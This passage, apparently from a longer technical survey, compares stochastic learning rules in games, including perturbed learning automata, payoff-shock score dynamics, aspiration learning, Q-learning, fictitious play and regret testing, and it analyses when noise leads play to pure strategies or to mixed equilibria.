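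Convergence is also slow in the other limit. With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, deviations from the mixed equilibrium take 1/(1.5λε), or about 670,000, rounds to shrink by a factor of 2.7.

Games with strict equilibria can take far longer, because players must settle on a lower payoff to leave one. In the Typewriter Game with ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, almost all the long-run weight is on (A,A). But if the players first settle at (B,B), a tremble into A leads one of them to settle there with a probability of at most 4 · 10^−13, so on average they stay at (B,B) for at least 2.5 · 10^16 rounds. Devices that played a million rounds per second would need about 800 years to leave it, so in any practical run the players stay at the equilibrium they reach first.

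## Other learning rules: where noise favours pure profiles and where it leads to mixed ones

In perturbed learning automata, noise affects which action a player picks. In other rules, it affects the payoffs that players observe or the way they turn past payoffs into choices. The effect of noise depends largely on how the rule treats actions that a player has stopped using. Matching pennies is again a good test, because its only equilibrium is mixed.

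### Random shocks to payoffs

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, study players who keep a running score y_ia for each action a. In the simplest version, the scores change in continuous time according to

dy_ia = U_ia dt + σ dW_ia,

where U_ia is the expected payoff of a against the others' current strategies, W_ia is a Brownian motion (a random walk in continuous time) and σ is the size of the shocks. The player uses the strategy that maximises Σ_a y_ia·x_ia − h(x_i), where h penalises strategies that concentrate on few actions. If h is Σ_a x_ia·log x_ia, the player takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(y_ia). Without shocks, as Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) recall in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, the strategies then follow the replicator equation. That is also the mean-field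 equation of learning automata at λ = 0.

A learning automaton learns only from the action it has just taken, whereas here the score of every action keeps changing, even if the player rarely uses it.

Cauvin and colleagues prove that in every game and at every positive noise level, each player comes within any given distance of a pure strategy in finite time, and does so again and again. If the players' strategies converge, the limit is a pure Nash equilibrium, so they never converge in matching pennies, which has none.

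The reason is easiest to see for a player with two equally good actions. Let z be the difference between their scores, which equals log(x/(1 − x)), where x is the probability of the first action. The payoffs cancel, so z is a random walk whose variance after time t is 2σ²t. Both actions have probability at least 5% only while z is between −2.94 and 2.94. If σ = 1 and the player starts at an even mixture, the chance of this is about 16% at t = 100 and 1.7% at t = 10,000. The shocks don't favour either action, but most values of z correspond to nearly pure strategies.

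This player's expected time to come within distance d of a pure strategy is (log(1/d − 1))²/(2σ²). With σ = 1, that is 2.4 units of time for d = 0.1 and 24 for d = 0.001. The paper's general bound grows exponentially in 1/d², so it shows that the time is finite but gives little information about its length.

In matching pennies, payoffs affect the scores too, but they only carry the players around the mixed equilibrium. Recall the function V = −log(x(1 − x)) − log(y(1 − y)), where x and y are the two players' probabilities of heads. It stays constant along the replicator equation, and trembles make it fall. Payoff shocks make it rise at an average rate of

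2σ²·[x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)].

Cauvin and colleagues show that the expected value of V goes to infinity. They extend the result to harmonic games, a class that includes two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. The players leave any region in the interior of the strategy space in finite expected time, but their expected time to return is infinite, so the share of time they spend in any such region tends to zero.

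We can't tell from average drift whether the players keep returning to the middle. If all payoffs are zero and each player has two actions, two players return infinitely often, because a random walk in the plane does, but three eventually leave every interior region for good, because a random walk in three dimensions does.

This differs from the absorption of learning automata at λ = 0. Suppose that, at (A,B) in the Typewriter Game, the row player's probability of B has fallen to 0.01. As long as the column player stays near B, B's score gains on A's by an average of 1 per unit of time, so the row player reaches an even mixture after about 4.6 units. An unperturbed automaton with ε = 0.1 in the same position has a 95% chance of never trying B again. Payoff shocks therefore drive players towards pure strategies without trapping them at profiles where a player has a better reply.

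### Which sets of profiles attract play

Cauvin and colleagues prove a stronger result about sets that contain all the strategy profiles using only certain actions for each player. They call such a set stochastically asymptotically stable if players who start close enough to it stay close and converge to it, with a probability as near to 1 as desired. A set is stable in this sense exactly when it is closed under better replies, counting equally good replies as better.

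Their formal definition also allows mixed replies, which makes it too strict. In the earlier game that adds a third action, C, to matching pennies, a losing player could improve by playing the winning side of the coin 99% of the time and C the remaining 1%. The set built from heads and tails would then not be closed, even though C always has a lower payoff than either. The set still attracts play, because while the others use only heads and tails, C's payoff is 0.5 and the average payoff of heads and tails is 1.5, so C's score falls behind their average score by 1 per unit of time. The theorem is correct if only pure replies count.

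(C,C) is also attracting in this game, because it is a strict equilibrium. The players' starting point and chance determine which set they end up in. Under perturbed learning automata, by contrast, trembles let players leave either set, and all the weight goes to the heads–tails cycle if λ goes to 0 first and ε second. Payoff shocks don't let players leave once the scores are far apart, because a constant payoff difference adds up in proportion to t, while the shocks add up to only about √t.

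The result depends on where the shocks enter. The paper compares its rule with Foster and Young's 1990 model, in which random shocks act directly on the strategies' growth rates in the replicator equation. Suppose a player is close to a pure strategy and the alternative has a payoff higher by d. With independent shocks of size σ to both actions, the logarithm of the alternative's probability changes at an average rate of d under the score rule, but d − σ² under Foster and Young's. The second rate is negative when σ² exceeds d. At (A,B) in the Typewriter Game, the players would gain 1 and 2 by switching, so shocks with σ² above 2 make this profile attracting.

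In a biological model by Fudenberg and Harris, the shocks affect reproduction, and the rate is d minus half the difference between the two actions' shock variances. A worse action can survive if its payoffs are steadier.

### Aspirations and the Stag Hunt

Aspiration-based perturbed learning automata keep the trembles but change how much a player reinforces an action. In the version that Chasparis revised in August 2026, player i receives a noisy payoff ũ_i, compares it with an aspiration level ρ_i, and moves its strategy a fraction ε·φ_i of the way towards the action it has just played. Here

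φ_i = ũ_i if ũ_i ≥ ρ_i, and φ_i = max{h, ũ_i + ζ(ũ_i − ρ_i)} otherwise,

where h is a small positive constant and ζ sets how strongly disappointment reduces the reinforcement. The aspiration level then moves a fraction ε·ν of the way towards ũ_i, with ν chosen so that aspirations adapt more slowly than strategies. In the 2018 version by Chasparis, which covered only noiseless coordination games, aspirations had to adapt faster than strategies. Slow aspirations keep the player dissatisfied with a poor action for longer, so its probability rises slowly, and Chasparis argues that this leaves more time to explore.

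The main theorem covers weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs. It assumes that payoff noise and h are small, and that a player always loses by leaving a pure Nash equilibrium for a profile that isn't one. Only pure Nash equilibria then keep weight when λ goes to 0 first and ε is then small. The published guarantee for the original rule covers only coordination games, so Chasparis counts the wider class as a benefit of aspirations. Aspirations can also change which equilibrium survives.

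Chasparis tests this in the Stag Hunt in which players rarely chose (A,A) under the original rule. Both players get 5 at (A,A) and 4 at (B,B), and a player who chooses A against B gets 1 while the other gets 3. The step size and exploration rate are again 0.06 and 0.04, with ν = 0.06, h = 0.04, ζ = 30 and ten runs for each simulation length. With aspirations, the frequency of (A,A) approaches 1 as the runs get longer, with or without payoff noise, which Chasparis regards as confirming the theorem.

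But the theorem's mechanism, in which players tremble one at a time and settle before the next tremble, can't produce this outcome at these settings. A player at (B,B) who tries A alone gets 1 instead of 4, so φ_i drops to h = 0.04, and the probability of A rises by only 0.0024. Chasparis estimates the probability of settling on such an action as exp(−η/(εh)), with η close to 1.645. That is exp(−685), or about 10^−298, which is too small for any simulation to show a player leaving (B,B) in this way.

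Joint trembles explain the result. Near (B,B), both players choose A in the same round with probability 0.02², or about once in 2,500 rounds. Each then gets 5, which exceeds its aspiration level of about 4, so each raises its probability of A from almost zero to 0.3 in one step. From there, only (A,A) and (B,B) rounds change the strategies much, and the players settle at (A,A) roughly one time in seven. The move from (B,B) to (A,A) takes under 20,000 rounds on average.

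The players move from (B,B) to (A,A), but joint trembles can't move them back. If both players choose B near (A,A), each gets 4, which is below an aspiration level of almost 5, and reinforces B by only 0.0024.

Aspirations do have this advantage at λ = 0.04, but it differs from the one in the theorem. When λ goes to 0 first, joint trembles become negligible compared with single ones. Here, λ would have to be almost as small as 10^−298 for that to happen, and the players would then stay at the first equilibrium they reached for longer than any conceivable run.

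Payoff noise must also be smaller than the payoffs alone would suggest. With ζ = 30, a player whose payoff and aspiration level are both 5 reduces its reinforcement to the minimum whenever noise lowers the payoff by 0.16.

### Learning automata with barriers

*Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (2022) appears to directly contradict the results for perturbed learning automata. It modifies the reward-inaction scheme for learning automata so that every action's probability stays between p_min and p_max, where p_max is just below 1 and p_min = 1 − p_max. After a reward, the player moves the probability of the action just played towards p_max instead of 1, and that of the other action towards p_min instead of 0. Players never tremble. For two players with two actions each, the paper concludes that, with small steps and a barrier close to 1, the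 players converge to a Nash equilibrium, including a mixed one if the game has no pure equilibrium.

The two rules are in fact the same process in different coordinates. Set p_min = λ/2, and write a strategy x under the barrier rule as

x = (1 − λ)·w + λ/2,

where w can range over all strategies. The player draws its action from x, which is what a perturbed learning automaton with strategy w and exploration rate λ does. When x moves a certain fraction of the way towards p_max, w moves the same fraction of the way towards 1. For payoffs between 0 and 1, which the paper treats in an extension, w therefore follows perturbed learning automata exactly. In the basic version, the payoff is the probability of receiving a reward of 1, so the average update is the same but the individual steps are more erratic.

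The opposite conclusions come from the order of the limits. The barrier paper relies on a theorem by Norman about learning with small steps, so the step size ε goes to 0 while the barrier stays fixed. In matching pennies, this order leads to the mixed equilibrium for trembles as well. If the barrier instead approaches 1 at a fixed step size, players lock in at pure profiles for longer and longer periods. With p_max = 0.99 (λ = 0.02) and ε = 0.0001, each player's probability of heads fluctuates around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. With the same barrier and ε = 0.1, the players are close to a corner most of the time.

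### Q-learning as exploration vanishes

Q-learning players keep an estimate Q_a of each action's payoff. In a repeated game whose circumstances don't change, they update it by Q_a ← Q_a + α(payoff − Q_a), with a constant step α. Under Boltzmann exploration, they take each action with probability proportional to exp(Q_a/τ), where the temperature τ sets how much they explore. At low temperatures, they nearly always take the action with the highest estimate.

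This rule is closely related to the score rule. If players observe the payoffs of all actions, the ratios Q_a/τ behave like scores y_a in which old payoffs are gradually discounted. After a change of time scale, their average motion is U_a − τ·y_a. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm mention learning rules with such discounting, whose rest points are perturbed versions of Nash equilibria. In matching pennies, the discounting makes V fall along every solution, so play goes to the even mixture as α goes to 0 with τ fixed.

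The other order again gives nearly pure strategies. Suppose two actions have the same average payoff, and each observed payoff contains independent noise with standard deviation s. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of about s√α, and the log-odds of the strategy have one of about s√α/τ. Everything depends on this ratio:

| s | α | τ | Standard deviation of the log-odds | Time with both actions above 5% |
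|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | almost 100% |

But here a player with a nearly pure strategy can still switch actions often. With α = 0.01, the estimates change order about once in 22 rounds, however low the temperature is. By contrast, perturbed learning automata would hold a pure strategy for a time proportional to 1/λ. An invariant measure that concentrates on pure strategies can thus describe players who rarely change their action or players who change it often.

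Players can get stuck if they observe only the payoff of the action they take. Suppose the row player of the Typewriter Game has settled on A at (A,B), where it gets 2, and still has its initial estimate of 0 for B. With τ = 0.1, it tries B with probability exp(−20), or about once in 500 million rounds. If the column player stays at B and α = 0.1, the row player must try B 11 times before its estimate exceeds 2. Unlike a learning automaton, it keeps its progress between tries, because an estimate doesn't change while the action is unused. The waiting time is therefore mostly spent before the first try, and grows like exp(2/τ) as exploration vanishes.

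### Responding to beliefs

In fictitious play, each player chooses a best reply to their beliefs about the opponent instead of reinforcing their own actions. These beliefs are the frequencies with which the opponent has taken each action so far. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that the beliefs converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, potential games and, with suitable tie-breaking, games where each player has two actions. They can fail to converge when both players have three actions.

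In *Learning Dynamics in Games with Stochastic Perturbations*, Kaniovski and Young (1994) add noise to the choices. Their players have incomplete information about past play, receive payoffs that vary at random, and sometimes tremble. In games between two populations with two actions each, the process converges with probability one to a neighbourhood of the stable equilibria, whether these are pure or mixed. Fudenberg and Kreps had shown this for games whose only equilibrium is mixed.

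A version with random payoffs shows why mixed play survives. Let a and b be the deviations from 1/2 of the frequencies with which the row and column players have chosen heads in matching pennies. Suppose random disturbances turn each player's best reply into a smooth logistic function of its belief, with scale τ. Near the equilibrium, the mean-field equation is

da/dt = −a + b/(2τ),

db/dt = −b − a/(2τ).

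The terms with τ rotate the deviations without changing their size, and the other terms shrink them by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time, whatever the value of τ. Under learning automata, the rate is 1.5λ, so the attraction disappears when the trembles do. In fictitious play, the attraction comes from averaging past actions, and noise is needed only to make the players' current choices random. Without noise, their beliefs still approach the equilibrium, but each player has a definite best reply at each moment.

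In the Typewriter Game, the mixed equilibrium is unstable when the noise is small. If both players expect A a little more often than at this equilibrium, both choose it more often, which strengthens the belief. Noisy belief-based learning therefore doesn't favour mixed play in every game.

These players can't get stuck at a pure profile if one of them has a strictly better reply. At (A,B), a row player who expects B chooses B in the next round, even if it has never done so before, because its decision doesn't depend on its own past actions.

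The order of limits also matters less. Suppose players discount old observations, so that beliefs move a constant fraction α of the way towards the action just observed. If the noise in matching pennies goes to zero at a fixed α, the beliefs circle the equilibrium at a distance of order √α. They overshoot it by at most a constant multiple of α at each change of action, while averaging pulls them back. Q-learning with fully observed, noiseless payoffs follows the same process at zero temperature, because its estimated payoffs are exactly the payoffs against the discounted frequencies.

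The three kinds of rule compare as follows in matching pennies:

| Rule | Noise to 0 at a fixed step size | Step size to 0 at fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed learning automata, with trembles or barriers | pure strategies, held for longer and longer | strategies near the mixed equilibrium |
| Boltzmann Q-learning, all payoffs observed | nearly pure strategies that keep switching | strategies near the mixed equilibrium |
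| Discounted fictitious play | beliefs near the mixed equilibrium, pure choices | beliefs and choice probabilities near the mixed equilibrium |

### Adding a pull towards mixing

Designers of algorithms for zero-sum games sometimes want the strategies themselves, and not just their averages, to approach a mixed equilibrium. In *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022) proposed adding μ(r_a − x_a)/x_a to the payoff of each action a, where x_a is the probability that the player uses a, r is a fixed reference strategy that uses every action, and μ is a small mutation rate. The term is positive for actions that the player uses less often than r prescribes. It grows without limit as their probability approaches zero, which keeps all actions in use. Despite the name "mutation", the term is deterministic and acts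 like the average effect of trembles.

Combining it with the payoff shocks of Cauvin and colleagues shows how the two kinds of noise compete. For a player with two equally good actions and an even reference strategy, the long-run density of the score difference z is proportional to

exp(−(μ/σ²)·cosh z).

Without shocks, the player converges to the even mixture for every positive μ. With shocks of a fixed size, the density flattens as μ falls and shifts toward nearly pure strategies. This shift is very slow because the pull toward the even mixture grows exponentially with z. Both actions still have probabilities above 5% about 32% of the time when μ/σ² is 10^−4, and about 16% of the time when it is 10^−8.

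Regret testing reaches mixed equilibria by random search, with no drift towards them. Foster and Young introduced the rule in *Regret Testing* (2006). A player keeps one strategy, pure or mixed, for a long block of rounds and occasionally tries random actions. At the end of the block, the player compares the average payoff from each of these actions with its overall average. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new strategy at random. Otherwise it usually keeps the old one. Foster and Young show that in two-player games, with suitable parameters, the players are close to an equilibrium all but a small share of the time.

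At heads–heads in matching pennies, the column player discovers a gain of 1 when it tries tails, so it soon changes its strategy. At the even mixture, both actions give the same payoff and neither player has a reason to change. Taking an action doesn't by itself make a player more likely to repeat it, so a pure strategy has no advantage over a mixed one. Like learning automata, these players observe only their own actions and payoffs, but they can stay at a mixed equilibrium because their strategies don't change every time they act.
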